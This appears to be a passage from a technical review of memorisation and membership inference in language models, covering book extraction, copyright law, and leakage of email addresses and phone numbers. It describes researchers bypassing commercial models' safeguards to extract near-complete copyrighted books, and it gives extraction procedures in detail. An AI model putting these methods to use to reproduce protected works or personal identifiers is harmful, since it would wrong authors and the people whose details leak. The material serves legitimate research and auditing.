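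Copyright cases concern particular works, so this difference matters to both sides. AI companies have used low average rates to argue that memorisation is a rare bug, but a low average doesn't rebut the claim of an author whose entire book the model has memorised. Cooper and colleagues also argue that the variation makes memorisation claims unsuitable for class actions, in which one lawsuit covers many authors with a common complaint. Coverage differs greatly even between books by the same author, so evidence about one book can't establish a claim about another.

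The study took 394 days of graphics processor time to test about 0.1% of Books3. Testing the whole collection the same way would take a single processor more than a thousand years.

### Allowing for small differences

Document coverage counts only exact suffixes, so a different dash or spelling can exclude a passage that any reader would call a copy. The beam search described earlier from Cooper and colleagues can find such passages. It gives a lower bound on the near-verbatim probability and takes about as much compute per passage as generating 20 samples.

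The search needs so little computing because beam search concentrates on continuations that follow the model's top choice at nearly every position, and a continuation has to do this to reach the 0.1% threshold. At most two of its 50 tokens can rank below the top ten.

For one passage from *The Great Gatsby*, the search gave a lower bound of about 1% on the probability that Llama 2 7B generates a match. The bound was 89% of the estimate from 10,000 random samples, which took about 500 times as much computing. Twenty random samples contained no match.

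A variant of the method also compares each partial continuation with the true suffix. It drops any that can no longer end up within five edits of that suffix, and stops if none are left. This makes room for better candidates, which often raises the lower bound, and saves time on passages the model hasn't memorised.

Near-verbatim matching found 76 passages of *The Great Gatsby* for Llama 2 7B that exact matching had missed, compared with 1,606 for Llama 2 70B. Cooper and colleagues stress how quickly this number grows with model size, but as a share of all the passages found, it rises only from 32% to 37%. The additional passages for the 70B model had an average near-verbatim probability of 8.6%, well above the threshold, and one reached 86.3%.

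The underestimate can be even larger for other texts. Nearly half of the Wikipedia passages extracted from OLMo 2 7B had an exact suffix probability of zero under top-40 sampling. A document could therefore have low coverage by exact matching even if a user could obtain close copies of many of its passages.

### Generating a book from its opening

A model can have high document coverage and still be unable to reproduce the whole document from its opening. The sliding-window test supplies the true prefix for every suffix, so a mistake in one window doesn't affect the next. Someone who has only the opening has to prompt the model with its own output, so an early mistake can make the rest of the text diverge from the document.

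Suppose a book has 100,000 tokens, and a model has a 99% chance of generating each 50-token suffix exactly when given the true text before it. Coverage would be almost complete even at a threshold of 99%. But sampling an exact copy of the whole book would require about 2,000 successes in a row, which has a probability of 0.99²⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 540 million.

The sliding-window test is also useless as a way to pirate a book. It requires at least half of the book as prefixes.

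A near-exact copy is easier to generate than an exact one if the model can return to the original text after a small mistake. To test this, Cooper and colleagues prompted Llama 3.1 70B with "Mr. and Mrs. D", the first six tokens of *Harry Potter*. They used beam search to generate 50 tokens at a time and added each piece to the prompt, removing the oldest text once the prompt reached 3,000 tokens. From then on, the prompt contained only text the model had generated.

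The result was a nearly complete copy of the 304-page book. It scored 0.992 on a measure based on long runs of matching words, where 1 is a perfect match. Most differences were in spacing, capitals, italics, or British versus American spelling, though the model occasionally skipped a one-line paragraph. Because beam search involves no random choices, the same prompt and settings produce the same copy every time.

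The model tended to stop at the end of a chapter, so the researchers helped it continue by replacing its end-of-text marker with a numbered heading for the next chapter. These headings contain none of the story, so they can't explain the match. A better explanation is that the generated text was accurate enough to act as a very long prefix. For this book, suffix probabilities approach 100% when the prefix is long.

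Cooper and colleagues describe this as an extreme case. Lemley and Cooper (2026) add in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* that the same code generated hundreds of pages of *1984* nearly word for word from its first sentence. For *Sandman Slim*, it generated a different story that reproduced none of the book's wording closely. The story did name characters from the book that the prompt hadn't mentioned, so the model had some information about it.

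### Books from commercial models

Companies that sell access to a model usually add safeguards against reproducing copyrighted work. They also usually return only text, so a tester can't calculate suffix probabilities or run a beam search. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, instead gave four commercial models a short opening from each of 13 books and asked them to continue it. If the first response was close enough to the original, they repeatedly asked for more, without supplying any further text from the book.

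To measure the result, they calculated near-verbatim recall, the share of the book's words that appear in long matching passages in the right order:

1. Find runs of words that the book and the generated text have in common.
2. Join neighbouring runs separated by no more than two words, then discard anything shorter than 20 words.
3. Join the remaining passages across gaps of up to ten words, then discard anything shorter than 100 words.
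4. Divide the number of matching words that remain by the length of the book.

If a model reproduces 70 words, gets one wrong and reproduces another 45, the two runs are joined and all 115 matching words count, but an isolated run of 80 words doesn't. This measure is much stricter than most scores for single continuations, and it excludes correct passages that appear out of order. Like any measure of recall, it doesn't penalise extra text. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced 97.5% of *The Great Gatsby* by this measure, but its output included long stretches of the novel more than once.

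The following results are for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*:

| Model | Near-verbatim recall | Longest passage | Cost of the continuation requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

Ahmed and colleagues bypassed safeguards in some of these tests, so the results don't show what an ordinary user would receive. They also used different settings for each model and mostly reported the run that recovered the most text. The figures therefore show what was possible in particular runs and are a poor basis for ranking the models. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, so its 4.0% is weak evidence of how much of the book it had memorised.

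Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced more than 94% of four books: *Harry Potter*, *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*. The last two are in the public domain in the United States. Most tests on copyrighted books recovered no more than 10%, even though Ahmed and colleagues had mainly chosen books that Llama 3.1 70B was known to have memorised. Grok 3 reproduced only 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones*, but that is still about 3,700 words.

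For the same novel, GPT-4.1 scored zero. Its output had the right characters and similar events, including a pale figure emerging from the trees, but the wording was different. The text would probably still have scored as very similar to the original on a measure based on embeddings.

The researchers ran these tests in August and September 2025 and told the companies about the results before publishing them. When they checked again in December, the procedure still worked on some of the systems. The tests don't cover the many models companies have released since then, which may reproduce more or less text.

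### Is a text that appears only sometimes a copy?

Copyright lawsuits over AI have mostly concerned the copies that companies make for training and the copies that appear in a model's output. The studies of books also raise the question of whether the model itself contains a copy. If it does, everyone who downloads the model makes another copy of the book, even if they never prompt for it. In the United States, this could still be lawful as fair use, an exception that allows some copying without the copyright owner's permission.

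US law requires a copy to be "fixed", meaning stable enough for someone to perceive or reproduce the work for more than a brief moment. Lemley and Cooper expect courts to decide this by how easily someone can extract the work. On that test, Llama 3.1 70B probably contains a copy of *Harry Potter*, because a short prompt reliably produces the book, but probably not one of *Sandman Slim*.

It is hard to say whether a model has stored a passage that appears about once in 1,000 attempts. The other 999 outputs were not stored in advance, so it seems odd to say that the matching one was, just as nobody would say that a word processor contains every novel it can be used to produce. However, the matching passage may have a probability of one in 1,000 while each of the other outputs has a probability of one in 100 million. In that case, the model gives the original text a far higher probability than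 chance could explain.

Lemley and Cooper tentatively conclude that a work that takes thousands of attempts to extract is probably not a copy in the legal sense, even if the model has memorised it in the technical sense. Lemley has represented the defendants in several of the AI cases they discuss, though he had no clients as of July 2026.

A weakness of this test is that the number of attempts depends on how the text is generated. Beam search may return a passage on the first attempt even if its probability is only 0.1%, as long as every alternative is less probable. Whether a model contains a copy could then depend on which extraction methods researchers have invented. Lemley and Cooper accept that the answer will change as methods improve. They would prefer the law to consider only whether the model produces infringing output.

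Other scholars doubt that extraction shows anything about what the model contains. Haviv and colleagues, whose argument Lemley and Cooper discuss, compare it to reconstructing a picture from a brain scan, where much of the reconstruction happens outside the brain. Lemley and Cooper reply that a separate system has to build the picture from the scan, whereas a language model generates the text itself. This is a good answer when a short prompt produces a long output. It is weaker when the tester supplies the true text before every suffix, although even then the prefix doesn't contain the suffix.

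Courts have reached different conclusions about whether a model counts as a copy of works it was trained on. In November 2025, a Munich court held that OpenAI's model contained copies of song lyrics. OpenAI has appealed. The same year, an English court decided that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of Getty Images' photographs. In 2026, the Munich court also ruled against the music generator Suno. The court compared the model to a compressed image or music file and treated memorisation in the model as reproduction, according to The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026). US courts have not yet decided the question.

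The EU's highest court may not settle it soon either. In a Hungarian publisher's case against Google, the court's adviser, Advocate General Szpunar, considered the questions about training inadmissible because nothing indicated that Google had trained Gemini on the publisher's articles (*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, 2026).

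## How well do the scores tell training texts from other texts?

In the Hungarian case, nothing indicated that Google had trained Gemini on the publisher's articles. Membership inference is meant to provide evidence that a model was trained on a text, even if the model cannot reproduce it. The tester combines the N similarity scores into one number, sets a threshold, and classifies every text above it as a member of the training data. It is hard to show that a high score comes from training and not from some other difference between the texts.

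### Setting a threshold

SaMIA was the first membership test to rely only on sampled text. Kaneko, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Sampling-based Pseudo-Likelihood for Membership Inference Attacks*, use the first half of a text as the prefix and sample ten continuations at temperature 1. They then average the ROUGE-1 scores, which measure how many of the true suffix's words each continuation contains:

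predict "member" if (1/N) × Σ ROUGE-1(cᵢ, s) > τ

They choose the threshold τ with texts whose membership they already know. Raising it flags fewer non-members by mistake but misses more members.

Kaneko and colleagues tested SaMIA on WikiMIA, a benchmark of Wikipedia pages about events, with pages from before 2017 as members and pages from 2023 or later as non-members. SaMIA's AUROC was between 0.60 and 0.66 for four models with 6 to 7 billion parameters. Min-K%, which requires token probabilities, scored between 0.54 and 0.69 on the same models. Multiplying each continuation's score by its compressed size, so that repetitive text counts for less, raised SaMIA's AUROC to between 0.62 and 0.71.

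Scores with an AUROC in this range can't reliably classify a single text. For Pythia 6.9B, a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of the non-members caught only 20.4% of the members. If half of the tested texts were members, about two in three flagged texts would be members. That share would fall below one in five if only one in ten tested texts were a member.

Longer texts were easier to classify. For OPT 6.7B, the AUROC rose from 0.55 for 32-word texts to 0.80 for 256-word texts, although the longest group had only 82 texts and a standard error of about 0.05. Using more samples also helped, but the gains shrank after about five. Replacing recall with precision lowered the AUROC to almost 0.5. This may be because the continuations could be up to 1,024 tokens long, so precision depended heavily on their length.

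### More samples and longer matches

Hallinan and colleagues also split each text in half, but they sampled 50 to 100 continuations and took the maximum score instead of the average. They tested their method on four kinds of data besides the original WikiMIA:

- BookMIA has 512-word excerpts from 100 books. Half of the excerpts come from famous works that GPT-3.5 had presumably trained on, and the other half from books published in 2023 or later.
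- WikiMIA-24 is a version of WikiMIA whose non-members date from after March 1, 2024.
- WikiMIA 2024 Hard pairs two versions of the same article's summary, one from the end of 2016 and one from 2024 or later.
- The Tulu set has questions and answers used in post-training. Its members come from datasets that the developers of the Tulu models trained on, and its non-members from datasets they tried but left out of the final mixture.

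The table compares the AUROC for coverage, which needs only the model's text output, with the best result from methods that need token probabilities. The ranges cover different models.

| Benchmark | Models | Coverage | Best method with token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| BookMIA | GPT-3.5 | 0.84–0.91 | not available |
| WikiMIA | GPT-3.5 | 0.62–0.64 | not available |
| WikiMIA | Llama 1 | 0.60–0.65 | 0.64–0.74 |
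| WikiMIA-24 | GPT-3.5 | 0.65–0.68 | not available |
| WikiMIA-24 | GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o | 0.83–0.84 | not available |
| WikiMIA-24 | Llama 1 | 0.59–0.67 | 0.69–0.76 |
| WikiMIA 2024 Hard | GPT-3.5 | 0.58–0.64 | not available |
| WikiMIA 2024 Hard | GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o | 0.55–0.57 | not available |
| WikiMIA 2024 Hard | Llama 1 | 0.55–0.64 | 0.52–0.61 |
| Tulu | Tulu 1 | 0.79–0.85 | 0.84–0.92 |

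Coverage came fairly close to the methods with more access to the model, and on the Hard benchmark it matched or beat them. On most data it also did much better than DE-COP, an earlier method for models that return only text. DE-COP asks the model to pick the true passage from a multiple-choice list that also contains three paraphrases. It did about as well as Coverage only on books, where it scored 0.84 and 0.85 on two of the three GPT-3.5 versions.

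The OpenAI models in the table are old, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones. Hallinan and colleagues conclude that newer models such as GPT-4o resist membership inference better than GPT-3.5, and suggest that privacy protection is improving. The results on the Hard benchmark fit that conclusion, but on WikiMIA-24 GPT-4o resists less well, at 0.83 compared with no more than 0.68 for GPT-3.5.

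A simpler explanation fits both results. GPT-4o was trained on many texts about events before its training cutoff and none about later events, so it can continue an article about an older event more accurately even if it was never trained on that article. Most of this advantage disappears when the two versions describe the same subject. However, the Hard benchmark may understate how well the scores identify training texts, because a new version can keep sentences from an older one that the model was trained on.

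### Estimating the probability of each word

In *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation*, Niu, Ge and Huang (September 2026) get much higher scores using only the model's text output. Their method builds on SimMIA, which gives the model the true text up to each position and samples only the next word. They use these samples to estimate the probability the model assigns to the whole text.

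The method, WPMIA, gives partial credit for a sampled word with a similar meaning. If the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the sampled and true words is cos, the credit on most benchmarks is

K = exp((cos − 1) / 0.2)

An exact match gets a credit of 1, a cosine of 0.8 gets 0.37, and a cosine of 0.5 gets 0.08. The average credit over all samples is the estimated probability of the word. WPMIA averages the logarithms of these estimates over the text to get an estimated log-likelihood, LL.

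It then repeats the whole process twice, once with several known non-members placed before the text and once with several known members. The final score compares the three estimates:

S = (LL after non-members − LL after members) / LL alone

All three values are negative, so S is high when the text is much less probable after the non-members than after the members.

On WikiMIA, WPMIA's AUROC averaged between 0.82 and 0.85 over four open models, depending on text length. SaMIA averaged between 0.58 and 0.66 in the same tests. Niu and colleagues also tested three commercial models from 2025 on WikiMIA-25, a newer benchmark introduced in *Membership Inference on LLMs in the Wild*:

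| Model | WPMIA | SaMIA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Chat | 0.910 | 0.657 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.782 | 0.570 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.663 | 0.626 |

These tests used only ten samples per word, but each 32-word text still took more than 1,000 requests, because the method samples every word in three contexts. The GPT-5-Chat test cost $266.80, or a little over a dollar per text.

Most of WPMIA's advantage comes from the labelled examples. For Pythia 6.9B and 32-word texts, the estimated log-likelihood alone had an AUROC of 0.588. Adding non-member examples raised it to 0.755, and adding member examples too raised it to 0.848. When Niu and colleagues swapped three of the seven examples in each group, the AUROC fell to 0.487, slightly worse than guessing. Correctly labelled examples from GitHub gave an AUROC of only 0.565. Synthetic examples, which a tester can make without knowing any members, gave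 0.753.

Niu and colleagues take this as evidence that the examples need correct labels and should resemble the text under test. But the examples may also help by indicating which period the text is from. The members in WikiMIA-25 are about events from 2015 and 2016, while the non-members are about events from March to September 2025. Seven passages about 2016 would make an eighth about that year easier to predict, whether or not the model had trained on it.

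### Classifiers that never query the model

If the training texts and the other texts differ in date or style, a test can separate them without detecting any memorisation. Das, Zhang and Tramèr checked for this in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024), using "blind" classifiers that take the texts as input but never query the model. On all eight benchmarks they examined, a blind classifier did better than the best published attack on a model.

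One simple classifier looks for dates in a text and predicts "member" if none is later than a cutoff. On WikiMIA, it identified 52.3% of the members while wrongly flagging 5% of the non-members. The best published attack identified 43.2% of the members. A word-count classifier, which learns from labelled examples which words are more common in members, identified 94.7%.

On BookMIA, the word-count classifier had an AUROC of 0.914, compared with 0.880 for the best attack at the time. Some of the classifier's performance came from recognising authors and characters, but it still scored 0.803 when no author appeared in both its training and test data. Hallinan and colleagues later reached 0.93 on one GPT-3.5 model using the longest common substring. That is slightly higher than the classifier's 0.914, but they used about 500 excerpts, which is too few for such a small difference to be convincing.

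Matching the dates does not always solve the problem. One benchmark used books from Project Gutenberg, a library of free e-books, all first published between 1850 and 1910. The members were added to the library before February 2019 and the non-members afterwards. In between, the library changed the ending of a web link in its standard preface from ".htm" to ".html". By exploiting such details, a blind classifier identified 55.1% of the members with 1% false positives, about three times as many as the best attack. When it ignored the formatting and used only the book's own text, it still identified 16.6%.

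Even a one-month gap can matter. Another benchmark compared scientific papers from February and March 2023. The March papers were about 25 times as likely to contain either "GPT-4", which OpenAI released that month, or a label from the template of a conference with a March deadline.

Das and colleagues conclude that existing evaluations reveal nothing about whether models leak membership. They are right that these benchmarks can't establish leakage, but a blind classifier's success doesn't prove that an attack relies on the same clues. The word-count classifier learned from labelled members and non-members, while SaMIA uses labels only to set its threshold. SaMIA may therefore be detecting some real memorisation on WikiMIA, but we can't tell how much.

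Maricato repeated the check for sampling. On WikiMIA, a word-count classifier that doesn't use a language model had an AUROC of 0.97 and identified 90% of members with 5% false positives. No sampling score had an AUROC above about 0.60 on any of the five models tested. WPMIA's results on this benchmark are much higher, but still well below the word-count classifier's.

### Results on cleaner benchmarks

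Das and colleagues recommend testing models whose developers split the data at random into a training set and a test set. The Pile has such a split. Hallinan and colleagues tested members and non-members from the Pile and report in an appendix that coverage had an AUROC of only 0.53 or 0.54 for Pythia models with 1.4 to 12 billion parameters. Methods with access to token probabilities did little better. The best of them, which compares the model with a smaller one, scored between 0.56 and 0.62.

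Maricato used MIMIR, which draws on the same split, to measure how much sampling adds to a text-only classifier. The classifier alone had an AUROC of 0.646. Adding the share of the true suffix that the samples recovered raised the AUROC by 0.009 (95% confidence interval −0.009 to 0.024). Adding a combination of self-concentration scores instead raised it by 0.016 (−0.021 to 0.046). Both intervals are consistent with a small improvement but not a large one.

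If the split were truly random, a classifier that uses only the texts should score about 0.5, so the 0.646 is a problem. MIMIR excludes non-members that overlap heavily with the training data, which may leave non-members that are less typical of the Pile. Maricato's date check scored 0.556, so a difference in dates is unlikely to be the main reason for the higher score.

How the texts outside the training set are filtered can matter more than the choice of method. WPMIA averaged between 0.71 and 0.73 on a version of MIMIR that filters these texts by the seven-word phrases they share with training texts. A text's ordinary likelihood under a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model scored 0.744 on that version. The same measure scored 0.55 on a Pythia model of that size in Hallinan and colleagues' Pile test.

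In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) tried to remove the remaining differences. They collected non-members from the same sources as OLMo 2's training data and kept only texts with fewer than 20% of their 13-grams in that data. They then searched the training data for a set of members with similar word frequencies and the same total length, matching dates and quality where they could. A word-count classifier averaged 0.50 on the result, so a blind attack would have little to exploit.

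The best methods still averaged an AUROC of 0.68 on this benchmark, which is good evidence of a real but modest membership signal. One of them adjusts a text's likelihood for its compressed size and, like the other leading methods, needs token probabilities. It averaged 0.59 on pre-training data and 0.78 on data from the middle stage of training. Shi and colleagues attribute the difference to the kind of text, since curated maths problems were much easier to detect than anything else. Deliberately mismatching the members and non-members could make a useless method look excellent, because it shifted AUROCs by as much as 0.42.

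More powerful attacks have not done much better. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tested an attack that compares the target model with many reference models trained for the purpose. On models with up to a billion parameters, its AUROC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings. An outsider could hardly afford to train such reference models for a large commercial system.

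### Leaks from individual documents

The other half of Maricato's study looks for particular details instead of averaging over whole texts. It used 500 documents from the Pile's training data, 300 with an email address and 200 with a telephone number. The prefix was the text just before the identifier. A document counted as leaked if at least one of 32 continuations contained the exact identifier and the model did not also produce it after a prefix from an unrelated context. The second condition rules out common strings.

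Pythia 6.9B leaked the identifiers of 83 documents, or 16.6%. These were 64 of the 300 email addresses and 19 of the 200 telephone numbers.

The share of documents that leaked rose with model size, from 5.6% for Pythia 410M to 8.4% for the 1B model, 12.8% for the 2.8B model (about the same as for its deduplicated version) and 16.6% for the 6.9B model. The share of identifiers that appeared after a mismatched prefix stayed at around 6% for every size, so the larger models were not just producing common strings more often.

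Leaks were about three times as frequent in code as in prose:

| Text before the identifier | Documents | Pythia 410M | Pythia 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code, markup or configuration files | 95 | 12.6% | 35.8% |
| Prose | 405 | 4.0% | 12.1% |

Prose documents still account for 49 of the 83 leaks because most of the documents were prose. In Maricato's test of ordinary continuations, by contrast, the gap between members and non-members almost disappeared outside code. One possible reason for the difference is that an identifier is short, so the model can get it right without reproducing the surrounding passage.

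Maricato argues that a model could not reproduce an identifier by chance if the document was not in its training data. This argument is more convincing for telephone numbers than for email addresses. If the prefix mentions a person's name and their employer's website, a capable model might guess the email address. The mismatched prefix would not reveal this because it removes those clues too. Larger models are probably better at such guesses, which could explain part of the increase with size. Running the same test on documents from the Pile's test set would show how often models guess correctly.

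### How weak detection and real leaks can both occur

AUROC can be close to chance despite leaks like these, as the earlier example with 5% of members exposed showed. If a test separated 16.6% of members perfectly from non-members and did no better than chance on the rest, its AUROC would be 0.583, close to many of Maricato's sampling scores on MIMIR.

The same AUROC could describe a very different situation, in which training raises every member's score slightly and the model reproduces none of them. If the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.583 means that the members' average is about 0.3 standard deviations higher. The two cases look very different at a strict threshold:

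| | A few members exposed | All members slightly higher |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.583 | 0.583 |
| Members caught with 5% false positives | 20.8% | 8.9% |
| Members caught with 1% false positives | 17.4% | 2.1% |

This is why many researchers also report the share of members identified at a low false positive rate. That measure can still miss a leaked identifier if the score covers the whole suffix. A telephone number takes up only a few of the 64 tokens in Maricato's MIMIR suffixes, so a continuation could contain the correct number and still have a low 5-gram recall.

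A high AUROC can occur without any leak. The word-count classifier would score 0.97 on WikiMIA even if the model had trained on none of the texts.

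## When does a match show memorisation and not just predictable text?

A model can reproduce the true suffix of a text it never trained on if the suffix is very short or follows an obvious pattern, or if the prompt contains the answer. For example, in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, Cooper and colleagues asked the chat version of OLMo 2 32B to repeat 50-token Wikipedia passages word for word. It exactly repeated 70.1% of 3,000 passages from its training data and 70.6% of 3,000 passages from after its training cutoff, so the first figure does not show a high extraction rate.

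Nobody would use this prompt in a serious test, but less obvious prompts can have the same flaw. In 2024, Schwarzschild and colleagues published a method that searches for an artificial prompt that makes a model output a chosen text, and counts the text as memorised if the prompt is shorter. Using a slightly relaxed version on Llama 2 13B, Cooper and colleagues found a 14-token prompt for a famous 17-token quotation from the ice hockey player Wayne Gretzky. They also found a 22-token prompt for a 23-token remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made during the 2026 NBA Finals, long after the model's training cutoff. Passing this test is therefore not enough to show that Llama 2 memorised the Gretzky quotation, though it may well have.

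### Text removed from the training data

In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model could still complete a text after they had removed it from the training data. They trained models with up to 2.8 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of web text. They then gave each model the first 25 tokens of every training document and recorded when greedy decoding produced the next 25 exactly. The 1.6-billion-parameter model completed 151,598 sequences this way. The researchers deleted these sequences from the data and trained a new model from scratch.

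The new models still completed up to 40% of the deleted sequences. This looks like a serious problem for using extraction as evidence, since a model could apparently complete a passage that was not in its training data.

However, this filter deleted only exact copies of each 50-token sequence, so a copy with one different word would remain. Liu and colleagues searched the original data for a random sample of the surviving sequences and found near-duplicates of every one. A stricter filter, which deleted any stretch of text that shared five consecutive tokens with a sequence, reduced the share that survived to about 1%. More of these survivors were simple patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeats the experiment with OLMo 2 1B and reports that many of the sequences this model completes are software licences and other boilerplate. Such text exists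 in many slightly different versions, so deleting exact copies would leave many near-duplicates in the data.

Cooper and colleagues reply that near-duplicates are effectively training data. They count a text as a member if the training data contains a sequence of the same length that differs from it by only a few edits. By that definition, most of the 40% were probably members.

The two papers disagree less than this exchange suggests. Liu and colleagues mainly criticise the practice of deciding membership by n-gram overlap, although Cooper and colleagues describe them as arguing that extraction is unreliable evidence of memorisation. Liu and colleagues report a high overlap between the texts a model completes and those it trained on. They also reserve "extraction" for completions confirmed to be in the training data.

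The point about near-duplicates doesn't fully answer their second experiment. They took texts too recent for the tested models to have seen, such as a 1,000-character excerpt from a news article, and made up to 2,000 garbled copies of each. One method replaced about half of the tokens at random. After brief training on these copies, even a model with 0.5 billion parameters could complete the original. None of these copies is within a few edits of the original, so the original would be a non-member even under the looser definition. But together the copies contained the whole text, and making them required having it. The experiment shows how a developer could hide a text from an n-gram search, but it is not evidence that a model would complete an unseen article by chance.

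### Comparing with unseen text

Testers can measure how much text a model predicts without memorisation by running the same test on texts it has not seen. Hayes and colleagues did this with Pythia 2.8B, comparing Enron emails from its training data with 10,000 unseen emails from the TREC 2007 spam dataset. With 500,000 samples per email, 4.4% of the Enron suffixes had at least a 90% chance of appearing, compared with 0.3% of the unseen ones. When they required only a 10% chance and allowed a very large number of samples, the rates were over 5% for the Enron emails and under 1% for the unseen ones.

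If the two sets of emails are equally predictable, predictability could explain about 7% of the apparent extractions at the stricter setting (0.3 out of 4.4). But the TREC emails come from a collection for testing spam filters, and many are probably unlike a company's internal correspondence. The comparison also gives no rule for deciding whether an individual email's suffix probability is high enough to show memorisation.

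A tester can also compare how different models complete the same text. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2026) compared OLMo 3 32B before and after a late stage of training. The later version completed 1.6% of the Python functions in one dataset from that stage almost verbatim, but the earlier version already completed 1.2%. The earlier version may have trained on nearly identical code, or the functions may just be predictable.

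Meeus and colleagues also looked for functions that the later version had rewritten in different code. They ran the original and generated functions on the same inputs and compared the results. Depending on the model and dataset, 0.3% to 3.4% of the functions behaved like the original only when the later version wrote them, and shared too little text with the original for a text comparison to flag them. Without the earlier version as a control, they could not have distinguished these cases from ordinary programming skill.

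*Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a similar standard, counting a string as memorised only when a model predicts it better than the model could by learning the language from other texts. It concludes that many reported cases of memorisation would not meet this standard. Both approaches need a second model that has not trained on the text, and outsiders rarely have one for a commercial system.

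### Turning the comparison into a test

Cooper and colleagues keep the model fixed and compare each text with matched controls. Their method, called a conformal test, has five steps:

1. Fix the model, the prefix and suffix lengths, the decoding settings, the score and an acceptable false-positive rate α before seeing any results.
2. Collect m controls by the same rule as the texts under test, so that they have the same source, format and length.
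3. Score the controls and the tested text in exactly the same way.
4. Calculate the p-value of the tested text from its rank among the controls.
5. Claim memorisation if the p-value is no higher than α.

The p-value is

p-value = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high as the tested text) / (m + 1)

This is equivalent to requiring the tested text to score strictly above the K-th highest control score, where K is α(m + 1) rounded down.

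Suppose a tester has 99 controls and accepts a false-positive rate of 1%. Then K = 0.01 × 100 = 1, so the threshold is the highest control score. The two highest suffix probabilities among the controls are 0.0002 and 0.00006. A text with a suffix probability of 0.003 scores higher than every control, so its p-value is 1/100 and the tester can claim that the model memorised it. A text with a probability of 0.0001 scores higher than all but one, so its p-value is 2/100 and the tester makes no claim. The tester also makes no claim about a text that ties with the highest control.

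The false-positive rate is 1% because, if the tested text is a non-member chosen by the same rule as the 99 controls, each of the 100 texts is equally likely to have the highest score. The tested text would therefore come first at most 1% of the time, however the scores are distributed. With m controls, the p-value can't be lower than 1/(m + 1), so a tester needs at least 99 controls for a 1% false-positive rate and 999 for 0.1%.

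The test also accounts for prompts that contain the answer, because if a model repeats the controls as readily as the tested texts, the threshold rises and the tester does not claim memorisation.

### What the guarantee covers

The 1% is an average over all the sets of controls the tester might have drawn. A particular set may contain no highly predictable text, which makes its threshold too low. If the tester draws the controls independently, the true false-positive rate is above 1% for about 37% of possible sets of 99 controls, and above 3% for about 5% of them. Larger sets are more reliable. With 5,000 controls and a target of 0.1%, the true rate is between about 0.03% and 0.2% for 95% of sets.

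The guarantee also applies to only one text at a time. Someone who tests 1,000 non-members at a 1% false-positive rate should expect about ten false claims. With 5,000 controls and the simplest correction (Bonferroni), a tester could test at most 250 texts while keeping the chance of any false claim to 5% or less.

As with other extraction tests, a failure is not evidence that the model has not memorised the text.

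### Short and long suffixes

Cooper and colleagues applied the test to OLMo 2 32B with 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries dated between January 2021 and December 2023, when the model's training data ends. As controls, they used 5,000 passages from entries dated 2024. Every passage had a 50-token prefix, and the researchers tried suffixes of 10 and 50 tokens. The first two rows of the table use greedy decoding, and the last two use suffix probabilities under top-40 sampling.

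| | 10-token suffix | 50-token suffix |
|---|---|---|
| Members reproduced exactly | 7.54% | 0.74% |
| False-positive rate estimated from the controls | 1.84% | 0.04% |
| Suffix probability needed for a 0.1% false-positive rate | 95% | 0.00089% |
| Members above that threshold, minus the false-positive rate | 1.06% | 2.64% |

Someone who tested only members with 10-token suffixes would attribute the whole 7.54% to memorisation, although predictable text could account for about a quarter of it. The problem is worse for shorter suffixes. Greedy decoding got the next token right for 65% of members and 58% of controls.

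Only one control had its 50-token suffix reproduced exactly, and that control contained text from before the training cutoff. The true false-positive rate is therefore probably lower than 0.04%.

Longer suffixes produce fewer exact matches but more evidence of memorisation. Many 10-token suffixes are so predictable that the model must give one a probability close to 1 before that counts as evidence of memorisation. A 50-token suffix can count as memorised even if the model would generate it only about once in 112,000 samples, because the model almost never gives that high a probability to a suffix it wasn't trained on.

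The controls also help show whether larger models memorise more or simply predict better. Cooper and colleagues sampled from the whole vocabulary and corrected for false positives at a target rate of 0.1%. They found that OLMo 2 7B had memorised 2.74% of the passages, the 13B model 3.68% and the 32B model 3.70%. The 7B model's rate is clearly lower, but the results at this strict level don't separate the 13B and 32B models. With a false-positive rate of 10%, the estimates rose with model size, from 15.78% to 19.82% and 23.22%.

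### Setting a threshold for one book

For whole books, Cooper and colleagues compared each of four books from Llama 3.1's training data with a later book by the same author. They ran the sliding-window test on both books with Llama 3.1 70B. They then took the highest suffix probability in the later book, rounded it up to a power of ten, and used that as the threshold for the earlier book. The last column gives the earlier book's document coverage at that threshold.

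| Book in the training data | Control | Threshold | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Da Vinci Code* | *The Secret of Secrets* | 10⁻²¹ | 68.5% |
| *The Hunger Games* | *Sunrise on the Reaping* | 10⁻²⁷ | 53.3% |
| *We Were Eight Years in Power* | *The Message* | 10⁻²⁴ | 31.3% |
| *Killer Instinct* | *The Oligarch's Daughter* | 10⁻²⁴ | almost none |

These thresholds are low because each is a product of 50 probabilities. A suffix reaches 10⁻²¹ if the geometric mean probability of its tokens is about 38%. Apart from quotations, no passage in *The Secret of Secrets* exceeded 10⁻²¹, even though the book belongs to the same series as *The Da Vinci Code*.

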